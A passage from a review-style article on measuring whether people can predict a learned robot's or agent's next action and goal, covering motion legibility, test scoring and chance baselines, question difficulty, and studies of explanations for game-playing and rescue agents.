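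*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports an experiment on both kinds of inference that used a less artificial task with building blocks. In the goal trials, people saw an agent's action on an initial arrangement of blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it intended to build. In the action trials, they considered two possible first actions. A model of the agent's planning matched people's judgements better than simple heuristics did.

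### When the expected movement is ambiguous

Whether a person can infer a goal also depends on how the robot moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that roboticists had tended to treat as one. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. *Legible* motion lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

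A movement that is easy to predict can make the robot's goal hard to predict, for example when a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. Someone who knows that the arm is going for the object on the right will expect the hand to move straight towards it. But for most of the way, that movement looks much like a straight reach for the object on the left. If the hand swings out to the right first, the goal becomes clear sooner, but people who already know the goal won't expect that movement.

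Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) describe the experiments more fully in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects. To measure predictability, they told people the goal, then had them draw the path they expected and rate how well the actual movement matched it. To measure legibility, they asked different people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal.

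On average, people rated the straight movement 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one on a seven-point scale for matching what they expected. The exaggerated movement scored higher on a measure that rewarded early and correct guesses about the goal, with a mean of 6.75 compared with 5.73. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation between answers.

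For HERB, the straight movement was no more predictable than the exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and why. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. All five knew what HERB was reaching for, but their different ideas about its body and abilities led them to predict different movements.

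In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a dot's movement and guessed its goal. They were more confident and more often right when the movement was moderately exaggerated than when it was extremely exaggerated or not exaggerated at all. When it was extremely exaggerated, they were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

A learned grid robot's goal may be very hard to infer from its moves, since nothing in its training rewards it for making its destination obvious. If both goals lie far to the east, a person may correctly predict that the robot will move east next and still have almost no idea which goal it will reach. This matters most to someone who sees only part of a run, such as a bystander wondering whether the robot is coming their way.

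### Copying moves or inferring an objective

A person can also predict a robot's actions without considering its goal, by remembering what it did in a similar situation and expecting the same again. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared this method with inferring the agent's objective and planning from it. The paper modelled the first method as *imitation learning*, in which an algorithm learns to link states directly with actions, and the second as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the technique the grid robots used to learn from their teachers.

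Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people online and gave each person one of two tasks. In the medical task, an agent chose whether to give a patient one, both or neither of two drugs, based on six blood measurements shown as bars. The agent came from a simulation of HIV treatment, but the researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements. In the other task, an agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles whose colours determined its rewards.

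Participants saw a sample of the agent's actions and then predicted what it would do in nine other states. Some saw examples that an algorithm had chosen to help someone who copied the agent's actions. The others saw short sequences of actions that would help someone trying to infer the agent's objective. Afterwards, participants described how they had made their predictions, and the researchers classified the descriptions.

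In the medical task, 78% of people described some form of copying, such as looking for the example with the most similar blood levels. Only one person described reasoning from an objective. People who saw the examples designed for copying got 45% of the actions right, and those who saw the sequences got 33%. Random guessing would have given 25%.

The results in the coloured grid were more mixed. About 27% of people gave descriptions suggesting they had inferred an objective. One wrote that the agent seemed to be "always working towards a blue square" and that they had chosen the simplest path to one. Another 15% described copying, and the remaining descriptions were too vague to classify. The 20 people who described inferring an objective predicted 66% of the moves correctly, while the 11 who described copying predicted 27% correctly, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

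The kind of sample made no significant difference to people's overall accuracy in the grid, although it made a large difference in computer simulations. A program that inferred the objective got all nine test moves right from the sequences designed for it, while a program that copied got only one right from the same sequences. People's results were less extreme than either program's, perhaps because people mixed methods or noticed different things. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions said that only the colours mattered.

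The large contrast between the medical task and the grid is fairly strong evidence that people approach different tasks differently. It is less clear that inferring the objective caused the better predictions in the grid. People described their methods only after making their predictions, and those who happened to spot the agent's objective would have had more to say about it. The result does agree with Narayan's finding that people who reasoned roughly this way predicted best.

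Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity may affect which method people use. Planning was also much harder in the medical task than on a grid, where anyone can see where a step leads. To plan a treatment, a person would have had to work out how each drug would change six unfamiliar measurements.

The two methods should lead to different mistakes on the two tests, although Lage and colleagues tested only action prediction. A person who copies the agent's past choices might predict the next drug fairly often but fail to identify whether the agent was trying to eliminate an infection or limit side effects. A person who has correctly inferred the agent's goal should identify it easily, but will mispredict its actions wherever training left the agent with a poor policy.

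The teachers in the paired study could have made their predictions by remembering the moves they had demonstrated, or by working out what a robot following the rule they had tried to teach would do. Remembered moves help most in cells on or near a demonstrated path, and even there the robot may have planned a different move. The rule gives a destination for every starting cell, but not the route. If the robot had learned the rule, a teacher who relied on it could predict every destination correctly and still get a move wrong wherever two routes to the same goal were equally short.

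## How should the questions be chosen and the answers scored?

A teacher who knows which goal the robot is heading for, but not which of two equally short routes it takes, could score 100% on one action test and 70% on another, depending on which cells the researcher picks and which answers count as correct. Researchers face similar choices with the goal test, and both tests are harder to design when the robot doesn't move on a grid.

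### Five possible measures

Gyevnar and Towers compare five ways to test whether an explanation helps people understand an agent. The examples in the table use the soldier from their game world.

| Measure | Example | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the soldier step north or attack? | Suits any environment; easy to check against the policy | Can be easy to guess; difficult with many or continuous actions; little insight into long tasks |
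| Overall goal | Is it protecting the villager or only killing skeletons? | Easy to score; still works when the environment varies | Researchers have to write several reward functions and train an agent on each |
| Sub-goal | Is it making for the nearest bridge or the skeletons' cave? | Useful insight into long tasks | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Which change to the scene would make it act differently? | Suits any environment; easy to check against the policy | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
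| Time taken | How long did the person need to answer? | Easy to measure | Very noisy |

The counterfactual question tests whether people know what an action depends on. In one example, moving the villager three tiles closer gives the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton instead of stepping north. Participants could pick this change from a list or make it themselves in an interactive version of the game. The question is less useful for the grid robot in the paired study because the robot's state is just the cell it occupies. The only possible change is to put the robot in another cell, so the question becomes another test of predicting its action.

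Researchers can also have people predict several actions in a row. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched three runs of an agent in a grid world and the start of another, then predicted its next five steps. Someone guessing at random among four possible moves would get all five right only about once in a thousand attempts. But one early mistake can make the later predictions wrong too, because the person is now imagining the agent in the wrong cell. Researchers could show the agent's true position after each prediction, although this would teach people about the policy during the test.

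The explanations shown to people should not state the answer to the question. If the explanation for the soldier's behaviour includes "it will now step north", a correct prediction shows only that the person read it. Gyevnar and Towers point out that tests with action questions therefore cannot use explanations that mention the next action, even where users would need that information in practice. Similarly, tests with goal questions cannot use explanations that fully describe the goal, and counterfactual explanations usually contain the answer to a counterfactual question. Sub-goal questions have the advantage that knowing the next action or the final goal does not reveal the answer.

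The researcher can avoid some of these restrictions by explaining the robot's behaviour in one state and testing people on another. The explanation can then include the next action, since people still have to work out what it implies for the test state. If the explanations are trajectories, the researcher needs to choose test cells that are not on the paths people have watched.

Gyevnar and Towers also want every study to include a group that receives no explanation, in case people can answer the questions without one. They suggest this group could instead read a plain description of the agent's next action in some studies. Any mistakes they made would then presumably come from confusion about the task or the answer buttons, so their score would be the practical maximum for the test.

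### When two moves are equally good

On the four-by-four grid, moving up and moving right are equally good in nine of 15 cells. Suppose the robot has a fixed habit in those nine cells, such as always moving up. A person who knows the goal but not the habit will still score 70% on average.

This person has made no mistake about the robot's goal, so a researcher may want to give them full marks. The simplest ways to do this are to accept either tied move or leave the nine cells out of the test. The table compares the expected scores.

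| Scoring method | Guesses among four moves | Knows only the goal | Knows every arrow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept only the robot's actual move | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| Accept any tied move | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave out cells with ties | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Accepting any tied move makes a guess more likely to be right, because half the possible answers are correct in nine of the cells. Leaving out those cells avoids this but removes 60% of the grid from the test. The six remaining cells all lie along the top and right edges, where the robot moves straight along the wall to the goal. A person could get them all right without knowing anything about how the robot behaves in the middle.

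Both methods also remove the difference between knowing the robot's goal and knowing its exact moves, which was the reason for having an action test in addition to a goal test. Someone who has noticed that the robot always moves up first knows more about its policy than someone who knows only its goal. Only the actual move should count if the researcher wants to test whether a bystander can anticipate the robot's next step, but accepting either move makes sense if the aim is to test whether people understand what the robot is doing.

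If a robot chooses at random whenever two actions are tied, even the best possible predictions will sometimes be wrong. For example, if nobody could correctly predict more than 70% of its moves on average, 70% should count as a perfect score.

The researcher could also ask people to give a probability for each move. In a tied cell, someone who knows only the goal would put 50% on up and 50% on right. Someone with no idea would put 25% on each of the four moves, and someone who knows the robot's habit would put 100% on up. One such answer can distinguish these three people, which a single choice of move cannot do. But assigning four probabilities takes longer than choosing a move, and the scoring has to reward people for stating what they really believe. Averaging the probabilities people gave to the robot's actual moves would again score the person who knows only the goal at 70%. An easier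 version would let people tick every move they think the robot might make.

Exact ties may be rare in learned policies. The grid robots in the paired study inferred a separate reward for each cell, so the value of moving up could exceed the value of moving right by an amount too small to expect a person to detect. The researcher has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie, and should do so before seeing any answers. It also matters whether the moves are tied according to the robot's learned values or according to the task. If the robot has learned the task badly, it may have learned to avoid a move that looks equally good to a person.

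The scoring method doesn't change people's choices, so the researcher can report two scores, one counting only exact matches and one also accepting ties. A large gap between them would suggest that people know where the robot is going but not which route it will take.

### What someone could score without knowing the robot

A score means little until we know what a person could get without any knowledge of the policy. To correct for this, researchers can calculate how far the score is from a baseline towards full marks:

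corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If guessing would get 25% of moves right, a person who predicts 80% correctly has a corrected score of 0.55 / 0.75, or 73%. If guessing would get 50% right, the corrected score for the same person is 60%.

Choosing the baseline is the difficult part. Dividing 100% by the number of answers works only if people who don't understand the agent would choose at random. One of the three goals that Gyevnar and Towers propose for the soldier is to die as soon as possible. If nobody takes that option seriously, people are choosing between two answers, and guessing gives 50% instead of 33%. In their design, researchers train an agent on every goal in the list, so they can address this by showing the agent that tries to die as often as the others. People who always dismiss that option will then be wrong a third of the time.

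Always giving the most common answer often scores better than guessing. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much this can matter. The study recruited 112 people online and later excluded 11. Participants saw a request, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator, and a picture of a robot about to attempt it. They rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. When they had also been told the robot's expected success rate, their ratings matched the outcome 61.9% of the time.

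This is better than tossing a coin. But the robots succeeded at about 66% of attempts on average, and the researchers chose the videos to reflect each task's real success rate. Someone who predicted success every time would have been right about 66% of the time. With 66% as the baseline, people's corrected score is slightly below zero.

The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers never asked them for a yes-or-no prediction. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success and all other answers, including neutral, as predictions of failure. A person who thought success was slightly more likely than not might have chosen the neutral answer.

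A researcher can choose questions so that each answer is correct equally often, which makes guessing the most common answer less useful. For the destination test, the researcher would sample equally from cells that lead to the preferred goal, cells that lead to the other goal, and cells from which the robot gets stuck. People should not know these proportions, because they could use them to work out some answers by elimination.

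Balancing the questions changes what the average score means. Suppose a person correctly predicts 90% of the robot's successes but only 20% of its failures. On a balanced test with two successful destinations and one failure, they would score 67%. If the robot fails from only 5% of cells, they would be right about 87% of the time in ordinary use. The researcher can get both figures from the same test by reporting accuracy separately for each outcome. The low score for failures may matter most, because a failure is when someone would need to step in.

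Balanced sampling is impossible when the robot never fails, as happened with the best-taught robots in the paired study. Testing whether people can foresee failures requires a policy that sometimes fails.

Even with balanced answers, people can rely on knowledge of the task instead of knowledge of the robot. Someone who sees a robot holding a piece of rubbish next to a bin can probably predict what it will do next, even if they have never seen the robot before. The best way to measure how much this helps is to give the test to people who have read only the task description. Their average score can serve as the baseline for everyone else.

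### How little five questions reveal about one person

The paired study asked each person five questions of each kind at a time. This may be enough to compare large groups, but it reveals very little about one person. The chance that someone guessing among three destinations will get at least four out of five right is

5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.045

or 4.5%. In a group of 20 people who were all guessing, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of them scored that well.

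Good predictors also get unlucky. If a person has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of their score, which describes how much it would typically vary from one test to another, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

where n is the number of questions. With five questions, this is 18 percentage points. The person has a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right. Someone whose true accuracy was only 60% would do at least as well as them about 36% of the time.

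| Number of questions | Standard error for a person with 80% accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 18 points |
| 10 | 13 points |
| 20 | 9 points |
| 64 | 5 points |

The formula assumes the answers are independent. But questions about neighbouring cells may test the same belief, so ten questions may provide less information than the table suggests.

Group averages are more reliable than individual scores because each person's luck partly cancels out. But if everyone answers the same five questions, recruiting more people won't show whether those five happened to be easy. Giving each person a different random set avoids this problem but makes it harder to compare people. With 20 or more questions, the researcher can give everyone the same set and still cover a reasonable variety of situations.

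People can answer simple questions quickly. The questionnaire in the steering study described below had 144 questions and took about 20 minutes. Certainty ratings and longer predictions would slow people down, but a study could still ask more than five questions.

### Measuring how difficult a question is

Two tests with the same number of questions and the same chance level can still differ greatly in difficulty. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to estimate how difficult a question is before anyone answers it. Like Narayan, they assume that people predict a robot's path from what they believe about its reward function. They rate a question as easier when more of the reward functions a person might believe the robot has lead to the right path.

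Their example is a delivery robot that has to choose between crossing mud and walking around it. Suppose the robot's penalty for crossing a muddy stretch equals its penalty for three extra steps, but the person watching doesn't know this. The person has seen the robot take a two-step detour to avoid the mud, so they know the penalty is greater than two steps. They think any value between two and ten steps is equally likely.

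If the test also involves a two-step detour, every mud penalty that participants consider possible leads them to the right answer, that the robot will go around. If the detour takes four extra steps, the robot will go through the mud. Only penalties between two and four, a quarter of the range, lead to this prediction, so the question is much harder.

Lee and colleagues do the same calculation with three reward weights at once. Only the proportions between the weights affect the robot's behaviour, so they represent each possible set of weights as a point on a sphere. The weights a person might believe in cover one region of the sphere, and the weights that produce the robot's actual path cover another. The researchers measure the overlap and define difficulty as

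difficulty = 1 / overlap

The researchers tested the measure with 216 people, four of whom they later excluded for unusually poor performance. For each of three simple game worlds, they told participants which features affected the robot's reward but not by how much, then showed them five to seven demonstrations. Participants then predicted the robot's whole path in six new environments per world, two each of low, medium and high difficulty, and rated their confidence in each path from 1 to 5.

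People gave an optimal path in 86% of the easy tests, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the difficult ones. Their confidence also fell as difficulty rose (correlation −0.36). Any path as good as the robot's counted as correct.

This is strong evidence that the measure can rank questions. But the researchers chose questions from the bottom, middle and top of the difficulty range, so a random set would probably show smaller differences. The correlation with confidence is moderate, so many people must have felt confident about difficult questions or doubtful about easy ones.

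The same experiment gives a good reason to include questions of varying difficulty. Lee and colleagues compared a new method of choosing demonstrations with an older one. People taught with the older method did better on easy tests (90% to 83%), while those taught with the new method did better on difficult tests (44% to 37%). There was no significant difference overall. A researcher who had asked only easy or only difficult questions would have recommended whichever method did better at that difficulty.

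Using the measure requires assumptions about what people believe. Lee and colleagues assumed that after the demonstrations everyone knew only whether each feature was good or bad for the robot. They did not estimate individual beliefs. The method suits robots with a few reward weights better than robots with many separate rewards, such as the grid robots in the paired study. It also ignores the effort of planning, so the overlap could understate how hard a long path is for people.

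### Choosing the states

Choosing states uniformly at random suits a test of the whole policy, because the score estimates the proportion of states in which a person can predict the robot's action. But the robot may almost never visit some of those states. Sampling states according to how often the robot visits them estimates what proportion of its everyday moves the person could predict, which is more relevant to someone who lives or works with it.

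That estimate can make people's understanding look better than it is. A robot vacuum cleaner spends much of its time crossing open floor, so people who can see its last move will usually be right if they predict that it will continue in the same direction. The interesting moments, such as reaching the edge of a rug or the top of the stairs, would make up a small part of the test.

A researcher can look for such moments by calculating how much each choice matters. The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. A state is critical when one action has a much higher Q-value than the rest. Lee and colleagues mention that some methods for summarising a policy already use Q-value differences to decide which states to show people. Choosing test states with a large Q-value gap between the best and second-best actions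 would also remove ties.

Questions about critical states, where the choice of action matters most, are useful for finding dangerous misunderstandings. But an important choice may be easy to predict without knowing the policy. Nearly everyone will expect a working robot vacuum cleaner to turn away from the stairs, for example. Such questions can therefore make people look more knowledgeable than they are. A score on critical states alone also does not estimate accuracy across the whole policy.

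Unfamiliar states are the best test of whether people can generalise, because nobody can answer from memory of a particular run. Lee and colleagues tested people only in environments that had not appeared in the demonstrations. If a study uses a single grid, the researcher can record which cells each person has demonstrated or watched and report accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar cells. This is better than excluding the familiar cells, because the difference in accuracy shows how much people depend on memory.

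### Continuous actions

A car's steering wheel can turn to any angle within its range, so people can't choose from a complete list of actions. Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering a subset, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) did in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. Ten people saw the view from the front of a simulated car and logical rules that the researchers had extracted from the car's neural network. They chose which of two steering angles the network would produce, or said they were not sure. The wrong angle was a random one in the opposite direction.

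People chose correctly 64.8% of the time for one type of network and 60.3% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Corrected for chance, these scores are 30% and 21%. Wang and colleagues, who describe their study as minimal, conclude that the rules helped people understand the robot's decisions. The experiment cannot establish this, because everyone saw both the road and the rules. Someone could have chosen the left-hand angle just because the road curved left. Comparing them with a group that saw only the road would have shown how much the rules added.

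Putting the two steering angles on opposite sides avoids ambiguity, but reduces the question to whether the car will steer left or right. A person could get every answer right without knowing how sharply the car will turn. To test that, the researcher could offer two angles in the same direction and gradually bring them closer together until people can no longer tell which is correct.

People could also turn a wheel on the screen to the angle they expect. The researcher must then decide how close counts as correct, and this decision sets the chance level. If the wheel turns 30 degrees each way and answers within five degrees are correct, a random setting will usually have about a 17% chance of being correct. Recording the size of the error avoids the cut-off, but the result still needs a baseline, such as the error from always predicting the car's average angle.

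### Long tasks and their sub-goals

A robot that clears a table may make thousands of small movements. Asking people to predict one of them is nearly worthless, and anyone who knows the task can predict that the table will end up clear. Asking whether the robot will pick up the cup or the plate next would be more informative.

To score the answer, the researcher needs to know the robot's actual next sub-goal. Neither the policy nor the reward function has to contain anything that corresponds to a sub-goal such as "get the cup". Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for identifying the sub-goal, and they suggest that researchers may have to choose states by hand and label them with a reasonable one.

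Robot engineers have a similar problem when they divide recordings into stages for training. In *LM-X* (2026), a computer first proposes boundaries from physical signals, such as the gripper opening or closing when the robot moves an object, or the robot slowing down when it folds cloth. People then check each boundary and correct those that don't match the intended change.

Nobody in that work had to predict the robot's behaviour, but a researcher could use the same procedure to make a test. People would watch a recording up to a point between two boundaries and choose the next event from a list. The correct answer would be what the robot did next, which is easier to establish than what it was trying to do. The two can differ. If the robot reaches for the cup and knocks over a glass, the next event is the glass falling, and the researcher has to decide beforehand whether "picks up the cup"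 would earn any credit.

Having two people prepare the answers separately would also help. If they label the same moment differently, the question is probably unfair to participants.

### Robots and agents that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot using camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. Asking people to predict the robot's goal is still useful when they have read an instruction such as "put the soup in the basket", because the robot may do something else. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) examined five vision-language-action models in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* and found that the instruction influenced four of them less than the image did when the scene alone made the goal clear.

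A useful test would include scenes where several tasks are possible and instructions that differ from what the robot usually does there. The answer options should cover the ways the robot actually fails. The evaluations that Sheidlower and colleagues collected include good examples, such as a robot that grasps a can and then stops without putting it in the refrigerator. People should also see the exact wording given to the robot, in case phrasing the same request differently changes its behaviour.

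Some of these models write out their reasoning step by step as they work, and others generate an image of the next sub-goal (*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). Either would give away the answer to a sub-goal question, so the researcher would have to hide it. Alternatively, the researcher could show people the plan and ask them to predict whether the robot will carry it out.

The outcome can also vary even when the starting situation stays the same. In Sheidlower and colleagues' material, robots succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. If a robot succeeds 60% of the time, even someone who knows it perfectly will mispredict 40% of single attempts. It would be fairer to run the policy many times and ask people how many attempts out of ten will succeed.

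A limited search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that asked people to predict the next action or goal of a vision-language-action robot. The closest study, by Sheidlower and colleagues, concerned only success and failure. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) was originally meant to test whether a policy's generated video of the future helps to reveal an approaching mistake. People were supposed to label the videos, but two AI models did so instead, and their labels were too unreliable to support a conclusion. Even reliable labels from a model would not have shown what people can predict.

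A similar search found no prediction tests for language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel by taking a series of actions on a computer. Such tests are needed. In *From Control to Foresight*, He and Lim (2026) point out that users often approve an agent's actions one at a time and have to imagine the later consequences themselves. They call this demanding and often inaccurate, and propose letting users explore simulated outcomes before approving an action. Their paper makes this argument without an experiment, so it does not measure how inaccurate users' predictions are.

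An action test for these agents would need to group similar actions, because two differently worded web searches may serve the same purpose and nobody could be expected to predict the exact words. The researcher could offer broad choices, such as searching again, making the booking or asking the user a question.

### A specification for a paired test

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether watching a grid robot helps people predict it. A sound test could work as follows.

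1. Everyone answers questions about the same two policies, each of which gets stuck from part of the grid. If the participants have also taught robots of their own, they answer a separate set of questions about those.
2. One group watches explanatory trajectories, and another reads only the description of the task.
3. The researcher selects 12 starting cells for each policy, four for each of the three outcomes. None of them lies on a path that people have watched, and they vary in difficulty.
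4. People predict the next move and the destination from all 24 cells, with the two kinds of question in separate blocks and in random order. They rate their certainty after every answer and do not learn whether they were right until the end.
5. Before collecting any data, the researcher decides which moves count as tied. The results include the action score with and without credit for ties, and the destination score for each outcome separately.
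6. Next to people's scores, the researcher reports what someone would get by guessing, by always giving the commonest answer, and by assuming that the robot does its job.

With 24 next-action questions and 24 goal questions, the standard error of a person's score on each kind is about eight percentage points if they are right 80% of the time. If both kinds of question use the same cells, the researcher can count how often people predict the right destination but get the first move wrong.

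## How well do people predict a learned agent's next action?

Several studies have asked people to predict only an agent's next action and used the answers to compare ways of explaining the agent. The explanations made some difference, but people's accuracy also varied widely between situations, even with the same agent.

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested 124 people at Oregon State University who were not computer science majors and had not taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent that had learned to play a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each of 14 decision points it had to attack an object in one of them. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

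At each decision, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. Participants could therefore use explanations of earlier decisions to make each prediction, but not an explanation of the decision they were predicting.

### Two kinds of explanation and two kinds of score

The agent had learned to estimate how much reward each attack would eventually bring. It made separate estimates for six kinds of reward, such as the gain from destroying an enemy fort or the loss from damaging a friendly one, and added them up:

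Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the state of the game, a is a possible attack, and c runs over the six kinds of reward. The agent chose the attack with the highest total. *Reward bars* show the separate estimates for each attack, so people can compare its predicted gains and losses.

*Saliency maps* show which objects most affected those estimates. The researchers made them by changing one feature of an object at a time, such as its size or health, and recording how much the estimate changed. Objects that changed it more appear brighter. There were four groups of about 30 people each. One saw the reward bars, another the saliency maps, a third both, and a fourth neither.

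After the last decision, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. The researchers gave a description 25% for each of four ideas it included: the agent behaves consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for finer observations and deducted a little for misconceptions.

Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The reward bars probably contributed more than the saliency maps. Anderson and colleagues found that the two groups that saw the bars, combined, wrote significantly better descriptions than the other participants (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

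At three of the 14 decisions, however, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's next action least accurately, and the group with neither predicted it most accurately.

### Did the explanations overload people?

Anderson and colleagues attribute this to *cognitive load*, the mental effort of taking in and using the information. With four possible attacks, the combined display had 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps. At one of the three decisions, a participant who had seen both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, which objects were friendly, and a preference for healthier enemies, and predicted the wrong quadrant. A participant with no explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

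Other results support this account. Seeing both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone, and one person who saw both found the display "confusing all around". On a standard workload questionnaire, people who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps.

The evidence that overload made people's predictions worse is weaker. If the explanations had no effect on accuracy, each of the four groups would come last at about 3.5 of the 14 decisions by chance. The group with both explanations came last at three. At those three decisions, the group with neither explanation always came first. This is more suggestive, since it would happen by chance about one time in 27, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. The group with both explanations also saw more detailed saliency maps than the group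 that saw only maps, so comparing these two groups does not isolate the effect of combining the explanations.

The simple rule that worked at that decision, that the agent attacks the weakest enemy, was also a poor summary of its general behavior. According to the marking scheme, the agent generally preferred healthy targets, so a person who wrote in the description that it always attacks the weakest enemy would have lost marks.

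### Easy and misleading situations

Accuracy varied much more clearly with the decision than with the explanation. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of people with no explanation were right, and two of these four had only one enemy on the map. At two of the other ten decisions, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In those two, the agent had several similar enemies to choose from and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest.

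More than three-quarters of participants were also wrong about a decision in which an enemy tank threatened a friendly city. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, but many participants expected it to attack this one because the tank was weak or dangerous. The reward bars showed what people needed to know, that none of the six kinds of reward was for destroying a tank, and the two groups that saw the bars were the most accurate on all three decisions involving tanks.

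Many people who had seen the bars predicted the agent's next action by imagining the next set of bars. This did not reliably help, and it drew their attention away from the map, at least in the group that saw only bars. Members of that group mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than everyone else.

Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over the 14 decisions would have hidden these differences, because each explanation's advantages and disadvantages would have cancelled out. They also found no evidence that any group improved during the session. In the paired study, people predicted moves much better on the last test than on the first, but their robots had changed in the meantime. The tank agent's policy stayed the same, so the lack of improvement there makes it harder to assume that people will learn to predict an agent just by watching more of its decisions,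 although the later decisions may have been more difficult.

### Explaining an action by what it leads to

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) gave people the agent's reasons in words, whereas the tank game's explanations left people to work them out from bars and maps. Their 120 participants watched agents play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four possible actions.

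In the paper's example, someone asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks. The answer is that it needed more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. To produce such answers, the researchers drew a diagram of how quantities in the game affect one another and labelled each arrow with the action responsible. A program then learned the size of each effect while the agent trained. The explanation gives only the beginning and end of the chain from action to reward.

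People who received these causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better than those who received the baseline explanations, but they did not trust the agent significantly more. Anderson and colleagues, who compare the study with their own, note that it took place online and that participants chose their answers from a selection of the agent's possible actions.

The causal explanation still doesn't give readers everything they need to predict the agent's next action. In the depot example, the agent had one supply depot, and the program calculated that the agent would have preferred barracks if it had had three. The generated sentence mentions a need for more depots but not how many, so someone could understand it and still not know when the agent would switch to building barracks.

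The method also requires a person to draw the diagram. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) proposes a method that finds the links from recorded games and is better suited to games with many units. Its exploratory study suggests that experts found the method useful for inspecting high-level strategies, which is a weaker result than an improvement in prediction. A study may also collect predictions without aiming to measure their accuracy. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the only purpose of having 30 people predict a StarCraft II agent's next action was to get them thinking before they wrote their own explanations.

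### Explanations from a language model

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 29 people predict an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The agents were a medic and an engineer searching 20 rooms after a disaster. Depending on its strategy, an agent explored every room first, dealt with rubble and victims as it found them, or followed a fixed route. Participants watched an agent move without knowing its strategy.

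To generate an explanation, a program first trains a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to copy the agent's choices. It lists the answers that lead to the agent's current action, such as whether a certain room contains rubble. A language model then turns this list into an explanation in ordinary language.

The researchers compared these explanations with three alternatives: the same list in fixed template wording, explanations from a language model given examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the list, and explanations written by a human expert.

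People predicted significantly better with the generated explanations than with the template, the example-based explanations or no explanation. The size of each advantage is uncertain because the main text and the appendix report the same three odds ratios for different comparisons.

| Odds ratio in favour of the generated explanations | Compared with, in the main text | Compared with, in the appendix |
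|---:|---|---|
| 14.15 | Example-based explanations | No explanation |
| 18.14 | Template | Example-based explanations |
| 4.01 | No explanation | Template |

An *odds ratio* here is the odds of being right with an explanation divided by the odds without one, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If people were right half the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 4.01 would mean they were right 80% of the time with one, and a ratio of 14.15 would mean 93%. The labels also affect the result for the template. The main text implies that it was worse than no explanation, while the appendix implies that it helped.

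The appendix seems more likely to be correct. The study had about four times as many answers without an explanation as with each kind of explanation, so the comparison with no explanation should have the smallest standard error, and the ratio of 14.15 is the one that does.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions made with generated explanations and those made with human-written ones, and conclude that the two kinds of explanation performed equally well. This conclusion is too strong, because the test could easily have missed a real difference. It depended on 16 cases in which a prediction was right with one kind of explanation and wrong with the other. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of ten to six, and only a split of at least 13 to three would have been significant.

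The explanations may have worked partly because they pointed very directly to the next action. In one example that the researchers gave the language model to imitate, an engineer moves one room east because there is rubble two rooms east. A reader can predict another step east from this without understanding the engineer's strategy.

This advantage may disappear when the agent reaches its immediate goal. The researchers also asked a language model to predict actions from the generated explanations. When the agent's strategy was to clear rubble and rescue victims straight away, the model was right 80% of the time while the agent was still on its way somewhere, but only 40% when the agent was about to complete its current goal. The explanations covered that goal but often had too little information about the next one. People may have had the same difficulty, but the researchers do not report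 human accuracy separately for these cases.

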